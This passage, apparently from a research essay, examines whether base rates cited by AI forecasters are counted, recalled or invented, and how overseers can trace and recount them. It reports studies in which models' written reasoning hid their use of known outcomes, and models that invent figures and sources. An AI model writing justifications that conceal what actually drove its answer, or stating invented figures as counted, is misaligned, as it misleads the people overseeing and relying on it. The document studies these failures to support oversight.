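Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran similar tests on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared how early a probe could predict the model's final answer with how early another AI could predict it by reading the reasoning. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the answer much earlier. On hard science questions, the AI reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning roughly kept pace with the probe. The difference in how fast the two predictions improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate, was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on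 the science questions for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS.

Forecasts could resemble either kind of question. A model asked whether a popular incumbent will win may recall a familiar estimate. A model that has to look up 41 rail lines, compare their planned and actual opening dates and divide 9 by 41 can hardly produce the result before doing the work. Models may therefore be more likely to use a base rate they counted than one they recalled or invented, but neither study tested this.

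### Clean reasoning and remembered outcomes

A model can also cite a base rate when its forecast comes from knowing what happened. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 forecasting questions using only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened afterwards. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so models that followed the instruction should have done about equally well on both.

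The models did much better on events they had probably read about. When they had to reason step by step, this advantage was 0.097 for models trained specifically to reason and 0.067 for the others. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning-trained models' explanations contained no reference to later events, compared with 98.2% for the other models, and 99.4% were logically consistent, compared with 96.7%. The first difference is tiny, but the explanations did not reveal that the reasoning-trained models' forecasts drew more on knowledge they were not allowed to use.

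In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It cited a historical rate of 10–20% in its reasoning and gave a probability of 4%. There was no ceasefire, and the model's training data ran to January 2025. The model may have started from 10–20% and made a reasonable adjustment, or it may have recalled the outcome and added the historical rate as justification, and the text of its reasoning is compatible with both.

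Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models both for correct answers and for reasoning that appears to follow instructions, and that these rewards conflict when the model has already learned the outcome. They didn't test this explanation. Penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning could have a similar effect.

### Whether asking for base rates changes the forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues found that asking models for the historical frequency first did little to improve accuracy. If stated base rates largely determined the forecasts, prompts that ask for them should change the forecasts noticeably. Asking the model to reason in frequencies improved the Brier score by 0.014, and asking for several reference classes improved it by 0.004, but neither gain was statistically significant in their main analysis. A simpler analysis found significant gains from asking for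 the historical frequency and from reasoning in frequencies, but it ignored that forecasts by the same model or on the same question tend to be similar. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning worsened the score by 0.030.

A second study combined the prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for the historical frequency and also asking "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" improved the score by 0.004, which was not significant.

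In the first study, asking for a base rate first lowered the average forecast from 45.3% with a plain prompt to 42.8%. But a general instruction to reason step by step also lowered it, to 43.5%, so the cause may have been reasoning in general. Accuracy scores don't show whether the stated base rate produced the forecast either. Asking for a base rate could fail to improve accuracy because the model ignored the base rate, relied on a wrong one, or was already using a good one without writing it down.

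Metaculus asked the builders of bots in its spring 2026 tournament whether their bots "explicitly estimated base rates in a rigorous way". Among 41 bots, the correlation between a yes and the bot's score was 0.02. With so few bots, the 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.33, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. The answers were self-reported, and bots with and without the feature may have differed in other ways, such as which model they ran on. None of the 33 features tested had a significant link to the score after correction for the number of tests.

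The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* received counted base rates for questions about statistical series. These had a negligible effect on the agent, although they helped a simple baseline with no language model. Kevin Murphy, who built the agent, attributes this to the better data the agent found by searching. Ignoring a real base rate in favour of better evidence is good forecasting, but a forecaster that does so shouldn't present the base rate as the reason for its probability.

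In one of Murphy's examples, a base rate clearly influenced the agent's early estimate but would be a poor explanation of its final one. The agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, noting that such renamings usually fail and giving a base rate below 1%, with no count to support it. It raised its estimate to 65% after reading that the president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. Its final forecast was 28%, because the site used static map images that might take years to update.

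### When a justification after the fact is enough

One could reply that it doesn't matter how the model reached its number. Mathematicians often guess that a theorem is true long before they find a proof, and this doesn't weaken the proof. Reichenbach, who advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, also distinguished how people arrive at an idea from how they justify it. By that standard, 9 of 41 supports the 22% if the count is correct and the class is apt, however the model produced the estimate.

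A base rate the model didn't use can be more informative than one it copied its forecast from, because it gives the overseer a second estimate. For example, if the model reached 22% by reading about construction delays and a separate count also gives 22%, the overseer has two estimates that agree.

The agreement means little, however, if the model searched for a class that matched its forecast. Suppose an overseer thinks the true rate for such lines is equally likely to be about 22% or about 50%. If someone fixes the class in advance, a count that gives about 22% might be ten times as likely if the lower rate is true, and finding one would raise the overseer's confidence in that rate from 50% to 91%. If the model keeps trying classes until one gives about 22%, it will probably succeed whichever rate is true, so the overseer's confidence should stay at about 50%.

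A justification written after the forecast can be enough if others can check the count and the choice of reference class didn't depend on the forecast. The overseer could then rely on the argument and ignore the model. The overseer can't do this with an invented base rate, because there is no count to check.

To predict how the model will behave, overseers also need to know what drives its forecasts. If the 22% came from the ministry's list, correcting the list should change the forecast. Otherwise, the correction will have no effect, and whatever hidden influence produced the 22% may also distort the next forecast.

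How convincing a justification seems is a poor guide to its quality. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people read model-written arguments for possible answers to common-sense questions. The arguments raised their ratings of implausible answers and lowered their ratings of correct answers that had already seemed highly plausible.

### An experiment on base rates themselves

To test whether the stated base rate produced the probability, researchers would have to change only the base rate in a realistic forecast. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this with textbook problems instead. In one set, a test is positive for 90% of cases with a condition and 10% of those without it. If 1%, 10% or 30% of all cases have the condition, the probability that a positive case has it is 8.3%, 50% or 79.4%, respectively.

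Bayes' theorem multiplies the base rate's odds by the same factor each time, here 9. A plot of the answer's log-odds against the base rate's log-odds should therefore have a slope of 1. The models Jhang tested, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had slopes close to 1 when they answered directly. They can evidently use a base rate when the problem supplies every number. In a real forecast, the model has to judge how much the other evidence matters and has more opportunity to ignore the base rate.

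A version for forecasting could use yes/no questions about events after the models' training data end. Each prompt would contain the same evidence except for the count, randomly set to "9 of 41" or "32 of 41". If a model starts from the base rate and makes no adjustment, its probability would rise from 22% to 78% between the two counts, a slope of 1. If its probability stayed at 22%, the slope would be 0, meaning the model didn't use the base rate. A rise to 50% would give a slope of 0.5.

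The experiment would need a control for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards any number presented. Jhang gave models the same numbers either as output from an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. The random numbers' influence was about 0.95 for the small model Qwen3-8B but 0.04 for GPT-OSS, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (estimates move fully with the number). *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models are more susceptible when their confidence is low, and it may well be low for future events. Some prompts should therefore include "78" in an unrelated role, such as the new line's project number. Only a shift in the estimate beyond the one this causes would count as use of the base rate.

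Researchers would also have to rerun unchanged prompts to measure how much the probabilities vary between runs. If two runs differ by 6 points on average, as in *The Corroboration Illusion*, researchers would need about 111 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 points.

Many base rates first appear in the model's own reasoning, so the experiment needs a second part. Researchers could stop the model just before it states a base rate and make it give a forecast immediately. They could then let it write "9 of 41", change this to "32 of 41", and let it continue to a second forecast. If both forecasts are 22%, the written base rate had no effect. If the second rises towards 78%, the model relied on the written fraction.

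The model might disregard an edited figure that looks wrong. To reduce this risk, researchers could swap in a figure that the same model wrote on another run, such as "14 of 38". They should also run the experiment separately on counted, recalled and invented base rates. If changing an invented figure moves the forecast, an error in that figure can make the forecast wrong. If it doesn't, the figure affects only the reader, who may trust the forecast too much because of it.

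## Whether models know the frequencies they state

A forecast that depends on a base rate the model recalled from training can only be as good as the model's memory. An overseer who sees one recalled figure can't tell how good that memory is. Researchers can learn more by asking models for many frequencies that somebody has already counted.

### Rates for groups of Americans

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten large datasets about the United States, covering subjects such as health, jobs, drug use and crime. Of their 169 tasks, 75 split the population by one attribute, as in the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. The other 94 combined two to five attributes, such as age, sex and income.

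The score for each task runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (1 − D / D₀)

D is the total gap between the model's rates and the true ones, with larger groups counting for more. D₀ is the same gap for a baseline with no knowledge. A model that does worse than the baseline scores 0, and one whose rates are statistically indistinguishable from the data scores 100. On the 94 harder tasks, which all have yes/no outcomes, the baseline answers either 50% for everyone or, depending on which outcome is more common, 0% or 100% for everyone, whichever does better.

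Suppose 22% of rail lines open on time. Answering 0% is off by 22 percentage points and answering 50% is off by 28, so 0% is the baseline. An answer of 30% would be off by 8 points and would score 64. A score of 33 would mean an error of about 15 points.

When Plečko and colleagues asked directly for probabilities, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are public) averaged 41 on the one-attribute tasks and 33 on the others. The best scores were lower, at 22 and 17, when they used an indirect method. They asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and took the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its estimate.

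Two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, beat the open ones on a subset of 63 tasks. On that subset, a baseline that gave every group the overall average scored 46. Plečko and colleagues write that all the models they tested would score close to zero if this baseline were set as zero.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline uses the true average and a model has to recall it. But it suggests that one real figure for a broad class is often a better guide than a model's recalled rates for narrower classes. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found something similar when it compared models with surveys. Models were more accurate in only 7 of 164 combinations than a baseline that gives every demographic group the same average.

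Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web search on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, eight of them about marijuana use, and it still scored 0 on all 11. They leave the reason open. Perhaps few web pages break marijuana use down by, say, age and education together, so someone would have to calculate the rates from the survey data.

### What a recalled rate is worth in cases

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured models' knowledge as a number of real observations, a unit closer to the one actuaries use. The researchers asked models for 178 statistics from datasets on jobs, company finance and health. Most of these combined up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Such figures are unlikely to appear in any training text. The researchers also estimated each statistic from a few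 real observations drawn at random. On average, the models' estimates were about as good as estimates from five observations.

The average combines fields with very different results. The table gives the share of statistics on which OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a random sample did.

| Field | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
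| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

In health, the model's estimates from memory were about as accurate as estimates from a sample of 10 to 20 observations, while on jobs they were only as accurate as estimates from fewer than five. In finance, sample size made little difference to accuracy, perhaps because a few companies raise enormous sums and distort any small sample.

The models also had to express their confidence as a probability distribution over possible values. Their confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in health, but not reliably in the other two fields. In finance, even the best models' distributions covered 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations, whereas a well-calibrated bell curve would need about 1.3. Every model family tended to overestimate. Rewording the request or allowing more reasoning made little difference.

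In the actuaries' formula Z = n / (n + k), k is the number of cases that prior knowledge is worth. If a model's recalled rate is worth five cases, the weight on n real cases is

Z = n / (n + 5)

Suppose a model recalls that 22% of comparable lines open on time, and the city then finds records for 20 such lines, 10 of which opened on time. Z is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 22%, or 44%. If the city believed the 22% came from 9 of 41 counted lines, it would add the two sets together and get 19 of 61, or 31%.

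Without any real cases, Z is 0 and the city has only the recalled rate. That is better than nothing, but five cases are very few. If the true rate is 22%, the share in a random sample of five will typically be off by about 19 percentage points.

The translation into Z depends on several assumptions:

- The recalled rate has the same squared error as a sample of five. Renda and colleagues compared average absolute errors, which are related but not identical.
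- The result carries over to base rates. Many of the 178 statistics were averages, such as cholesterol levels, and not proportions.
- The model's errors are unrelated to the real cases and cancel out on average. In fact the models tended to overestimate, and a model may have read about some of the same 20 lines.
- The class is well defined. Renda and colleagues specified every group exactly, whereas a forecasting model often chooses its own reference class.

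The figure is also not always five. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) define a model's equivalent sample size as the number of real observations a standard statistical method needs to predict as accurately as the model. They gave an older model, GPT-4, descriptions of individual Americans and asked it to predict one further fact about each. When the comparison method was a random forest, GPT-4's equivalent sample size was at least 590 for home ownership, 41 for drinking and 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they couldn't rule out an equivalent sample size of only one.

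These numbers aren't directly comparable with the five, because learning how many attributes predict an individual's behaviour takes more data than estimating one average. But they show how much Z can depend on the subject. With 20 real cases, Z would be 0.95 if k were 1 and 0.03 if k were 590.

Asking a model the same question again adds little evidence for the frequency it states. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as the price of a house. The errors in these estimates had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated questions, rewordings and the two companies' models. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 answers contain as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.95) = 1.05 independent answers. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.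 An overseer who treated similar answers as independent confirmation would become very confident in any error they shared.

Stated ranges may not reveal the problem. Zou and Liu cite work by Hobor and colleagues (2026) in which eleven models gave ranges that should have contained the truth 95% of the time but contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

### Recalling economic history

Models know some frequencies well. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no search tools, for quarterly American economic statistics back to the 1940s. The table gives the model's typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

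| Statistic | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Inflation | 1.46 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth | 3.68 | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Growth in industrial production | 13.45 | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment and inflation almost exactly. For GDP and industrial production, it followed the business cycle but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings. Crane and colleagues point out that the larger errors for earlier decades may partly reflect a more volatile economy, and not only a shortage of text about those years.

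A model that remembers a smoothed version of a data series can be right on average and still give a wrong base rate. For example, a model that has lost the brief dips in GDP would probably give too low a figure for how often GDP shrinks in a quarter.

Some recalled figures match no published figure. Statisticians revise GDP after its first release, and Crane and colleagues asked for the first-release and revised figures separately. The answers about revised GDP resembled a blend of 59% revised and 41% first-release figures. The answers about first-release GDP resembled a blend of 66% first-release and 34% revised figures.

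Errors in most of the series roughly doubled as the dates approached the end of the model's training data, possibly because books and papers about those months did not exist yet. A model's figures may therefore be least accurate for recent cases, which are often the ones forecasters care about most.

The paper also describes how its prompt developed. At first the model often gave a range or no answer, so the researchers told it always to answer and never to give a range. This made sense for their purpose, since they needed a number to score. But a similar instruction in a forecasting prompt would remove the signs that a figure was a guess, and a reader could no longer tell an estimated base rate from a recalled one.

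### Evidence from newer models

Plečko et al. and Renda et al. tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a search in early December 2026 found no reruns of either benchmark on 2026 models. The scores of 41 and 33 and the figure of five cases may therefore understate what current models know.

A different test suggests that newer models still have large gaps. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about official population and health statistics in Nigeria, and on matching questions about the UK and the US. In English, the three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) got 66% to 79% right for the UK and the US but only 28% or 29% for Nigeria. Asking in Nigerian languages never raised a score above 31%. The Nigerian questions are less varied than their number suggests, since 81 of the answers come from a single survey report.

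The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% about politics, but only 26% about statistics. A model's general knowledge of a country is therefore a poor indication that it knows the country's base rates. The figures are public, but they sit in tables inside PDF reports, and models learn mostly from ordinary prose. Afolabi and colleagues suspect this is why the model did poorly on statistics.

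Models estimate frequencies more accurately when they are given the cases. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 viewers' comments about a new film or song and asked what share were positive, or what share discussed each topic. GPT-5.1 assigned about 7% of the total to the wrong category on these simple questions. Models given only a description of the film or song still did better than chance, but the comments improved their estimates.

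Even with the comments, the models had no tools for counting and estimated by reading. If a model reads about 41 rail lines and reports that 9 opened on time, the 9 could be an impression rather than a count.

### Why models state figures they don't have

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a body of text to produce similar text. Some of what it learns follows a pattern, such as spelling, but other facts are arbitrary, such as birthdays. The paper argues that after this stage, the model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*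 (2023) contains an earlier version of this bound.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much is missing from it. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that has learned what statements about birthdays look like can still produce a date for people whose birthdays are missing. The bound doesn't imply that the model will be wrong about every fact that appears once.

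The general result connects making true statements with recognizing them:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones in an even mix. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements the model could make, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage. If a model can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones at all, its misclassification rate is 50%. Each right date has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V| / |E| is tiny, and the model will be wrong almost every time it gives a date.

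An exact fraction, like a birthday, is hard to guess because there are many plausible values. If nothing in training distinguishes "9 of 41" from "12 of 38" or "14 of 52", a model that states one of them will almost always be wrong. A model that says "about a fifth" is more likely to be right because there are only a handful of other round answers.

A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and the second stage of training could teach it to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models guess instead because of how most tests are graded. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a fraction correctly would average 0.05 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was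 above 50%. The paper compares models to students who bluff in exams, and notes that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn".

NaijaFacts also grades this way, counting a refusal as wrong, so its scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were invented figures. A Brier score doesn't reward bluffing about the probability, but it doesn't discourage inventing a base rate.

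When Zou and Liu replaced the names of the features with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same uninformative answer every time instead of guessing. It gave specific numbers only when it could see the real names. This suggests that a familiar topic may be enough to prompt a precise figure, whether or not the model has learned one. Finding out whether a model can tell that it is guessing requires separate tests of honesty.

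### Which base rates are most at risk

Models are most reliable when recalling headline figures that many texts repeat, such as recent American unemployment rates. They are less reliable on rates for narrow groups, because each condition that narrows the group makes it less likely that anyone has published the figure. They are also likely to be wrong about countries whose statistics appear mainly in PDF tables, and about quantities that change sharply from one period to the next.

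A model is more likely to get an exact count wrong than the general finding it supports. Hundreds of articles might repeat a review's conclusion that most rail lines open late, while the count of 9 of 41 appears in only one table.

The specimen combines several of these risks. "Comparable lines" is a narrow class, and statistical agencies are unlikely to publish how many such lines opened on time. If the model gives no source, an overseer would do better to read "9 of 41" as "about a fifth" and give it the weight of perhaps five cases instead of 41. Five is a rough guide, because nobody seems to have measured how many cases a model's stated frequency should count as for building projects. o4-mini's results on jobs suggest that the number could be lower.

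## Whether an outsider can trace and recount a base rate

If a model names a source for a base rate such as "9 of 41", an overseer can check the figure instead of guessing how reliable the model's memory is. The overseer can identify the claim, open the source, confirm that it contains the figure, restate the criteria for a comparable case, and recount the cases. Software can do most of the early steps for pennies. The recount often requires a person, and it provides the best evidence that anyone counted the cases.

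### Finding the frequency claims

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations that human forecasters wrote for a tournament between 2011 and 2015. One pattern, "statistical reasoning", covers any use of past data, including forming a comparison class and deriving a base rate. It appeared in 19% of the explanations, while reasoning about causes appeared in 77%.

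The job cost about $400, or 0.7 cents per explanation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it, the two models agreed well on which explanations contained statistical reasoning (a correlation above 0.7). A model could therefore narrow 55,463 explanations down to about 10,500 worth checking. The share worth checking would probably be higher for AI forecasters, because many of their prompts ask for a base rate.

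GPT-4o would give an invented base rate the same label as a counted one, since it did not check whether the statistics were true. The statistical-reasoning label also had almost no weight in predicting accuracy once Karvetski and colleagues accounted for the other patterns. Human readers tended to rate longer explanations higher in quality (ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost nothing to do with the accuracy of individual forecasts.

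To check a claimed base rate, an overseer needs the count, the total number of cases, the rule for including cases, the period and the source. Tools for extracting numbers can miss the counts, which are the most important part. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces numbers in papers by AI research agents. It skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, indices or years, so it would pick up "22%" but miss "9 of 41".

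### Whether the source exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems, mostly from 2025, gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% had also left no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounted for most of that gap.

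Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests each address, and the share of broken links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because the sites block automated visitors, but most of those the researchers sampled were real.

Invented references to books and papers can be far more common. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% for the best model to 98.4% for the worst. The models rarely repeated fake references already circulating in the literature, so a list of known fakes would catch few new ones.

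Faulty references get into published reports. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund on a A$440,000 report after admitting that it had used generative AI. The report was dated 4 July 2025, and a corrected version followed on 26 September. According to the correction notice, citations and reference list entries "contained errors", but the changes did not affect the findings. The notice doesn't specify whether the cited works existed. If the references can change while the findings stay the same, a reader can't tell what the findings are based on. Rao and colleagues mention a clearer case of invention, in which a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

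A base rate recalled from training comes with no web address to check. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. It can do this only because the institute publishes that data, and the companies behind the leading models don't publish theirs. Even when the data is available, a match doesn't prove that the model got the figure from that passage, and a string as short as "9 of 41" could appear in an unrelated text. A failed search doesn't prove that the figure was invented either, since the original may have said "nine of the 41 lines".

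### Whether the source contains the number

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for a figure. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations of 14 models. For the leading models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But an AI judge found that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When the judge was uncertain, it marked the claim as unsupported, so the pages may have supported some of the claims it rejected.

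Fewer cited claims passed when the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 two tool calls per question, 79% of its cited claims passed, but with 150 calls only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so a forecast with many sources may look better supported than one with two when it is actually less well supported.

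In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where such errors enter three research systems whose agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarized one document at a time made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, while one that summarized all the results of a search together made them in 62%. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. A base rate could therefore be correct in the notes but appear in the report without its source.

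Searching the source for the number misses a common error, in which the number is there but refers to something else. When human annotators checked 256 numbers from papers by AI research agents, about four in five of the unsupported ones existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of these. In the specimen, the review might well contain "9 of 41", but in a table about road tunnels.

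Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with decoys, which are slightly different numbers, such as 21.93% and 21.97% for 21.95%. The checker certifies the number only if it fits its context better than every decoy. Of 85 numbers it certified, annotators agreed with 78. But it certified only 23% of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so an overseer who treated "not found" as "invented" would make many false accusations. An AI model doing the same job recognized more of the traceable numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

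Overseers also need to see the material the model had. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models that were set up to give the same output every time. Rerunning a model is therefore a poor way to find out what it did earlier. Web pages also change, so a forecasting system should save a copy of each page when it reads it.

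### Recounting the cases

Software can do the recount when a base rate comes from official statistics. Google's Data Commons combines public figures from sources such as census bureaus and the World Bank, and Google has trained models to look figures up there instead of recalling them. Such a lookup would settle a claim about unemployment, but probably not one about comparable rail lines.

If a table of individual cases exists, code can count them. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python programs to test statements containing words like "all" and "most" against statistical tables, and the results agreed closely with human judgements. A similar program could count how many of 41 lines opened on time, given their planned and actual opening dates.

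Somebody still has to say which lines belong in the table. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) sets out what must match before evidence establishes a claim. The evidence must concern the same objects and population as the claim and reach the same conclusion in every quantitative detail, and everything the claim names must exist. For example, a list of all urban lines doesn't establish a claim about underground ones. The paper also warns that agreement between AI systems isn't evidence of a match, because two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree.

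Sometimes the source gives only the total. If a review states that 9 of 41 lines opened on time without naming the lines, an overseer can confirm that the model quoted the figure correctly but has to trust the reviewer's count.

If the source names the lines but not their dates, a full recount means looking up 82 dates, two for each line. A sample is cheaper. If none of the lines exist, the first one or two lookups will probably reveal it. If the lines are real but the model has misclassified 5 of them, checking 10 at random has a 77% chance of finding at least one error:

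1 − (31 × 30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.77

Five errors would matter. They could mean that 14 of the 41 lines were on time, or 34%.

### A forecaster that keeps records

Tracing and recounting a base rate is easier if the forecaster writes down its inputs as it works. AuditForecast, a system built by Cao and colleagues, computes a starting probability in code and then adjusts the odds. For every forecast, it must fill in a fixed form with the method, data and assumptions behind the starting probability. For each adjustment, it must also record the evidence, the size of the multiplier, and why the starting model doesn't already cover it. If two adjustments share a cause, the system must merge them so that it doesn't count the same news twice.

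One published form concerns whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent took an overnight price of $296.71 and assumed that daily changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.53%. The price had to rise by about 1.1%, or 0.72 standard deviations, which has a probability of 24%. The agent then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak stock index futures, by 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for good company results:

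0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, or a probability of 19%

The shares closed below $300. Three deep research agents had given 75%, 45% and 43%.

A reader can recalculate this with other inputs. Two of the deep research agents cited the previous day's closing price, $297.84, which would give a starting probability of 32% and a final one of 26%. The overnight price was more recent and probably the better choice, but the form shows that there was an alternative. The second adjustment contains a counted base rate. The shares had traded above $300 on four recent days and closed above it on one of them, which anyone with a price history can confirm, though turning one in four into a multiplier of 0.78 was a judgement.

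Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, all within a week of the forecast. The two GPT models got 831 questions and Gemini got 709. The table gives Brier scores. The ordinary search agent used the same model without the form, and the market column gives the score of the betting price at the time.

| Model | Questions from | Search agent | AuditForecast | Market |
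|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4 | FutureX | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | FutureX | 0.1223 | 0.1211 | n/a |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |
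| Gemini 3 Flash | FutureX | 0.1671 | 0.1324 | n/a |

AuditForecast beat the search agent in all nine comparisons and the market in four of six. On a separate set of 142 Polymarket questions, it also beat three deep research agents and cost less than any of them. So keeping records didn't reduce accuracy here. But the gains were uneven. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2517 with AuditForecast and 0.2538 without, both slightly worse than always saying 50%.

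Cao and colleagues used the forms to audit the agent's forecasts about stock prices. One AI judge drew up categories of method and data source from the forms, and a second sorted the forms into them. In 91.8% of these forecasts, the agent had assumed a distribution of prices, as in the Apple example, and calculated the probability from it. Its data sources varied more. It estimated the size of daily price movements from past prices, option prices, or a blend of the two. All three gave better starting probabilities than the market's.

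This audit used the agent's written record to check whether it used a quantitative model, whether it used the same one each time, and where it said its data came from. The audit did not compare the recorded prices with the exchange's, so an agent that invented $296.71 and attributed it to Yahoo would have been put in the same category as one that looked it up.

Stock prices are also about the easiest case. Anyone can look them up, a standard formula turns them into a probability, and nobody has to decide which past cases are comparable. The two other published forms, about a singer and a baseball game, lack these advantages.

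The singer's form concerns whether Olivia Dean would have more than 206 million streams in a week. The agent found 21.28 million daily streams on Spotify, or about 149 million a week. It then assumed that the worldwide total for such an artist is "typically" 1.45 to 1.55 times the Spotify figure. The forecast depends on this ratio, because anything below 1.38 would put the total under 206 million. Yet the form gives no source for it and names no other artists. It is a claim about comparable cases with no cases behind it. The agent also assumed "moderate variance" around the ratio without giving a number, so a reader can't reproduce the starting probability of 72%. (The answer turned out to be yes.)

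A reader can't reproduce the base rate on the baseball form either. The form gives a formula based on the two teams' records, 11 wins in 26 games for Seattle and 14 in 24 for St. Louis. The formula gives Seattle a 34% chance, but the form lists 47%. The agent says it pulled both records towards 50% because the season was young, but doesn't say how far. To get 47%, it must have given each record a credibility weight of about 0.19. That weight may be sensible, but it should be on the form so that readers don't have to infer it.

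### Sources that exist and are wrong

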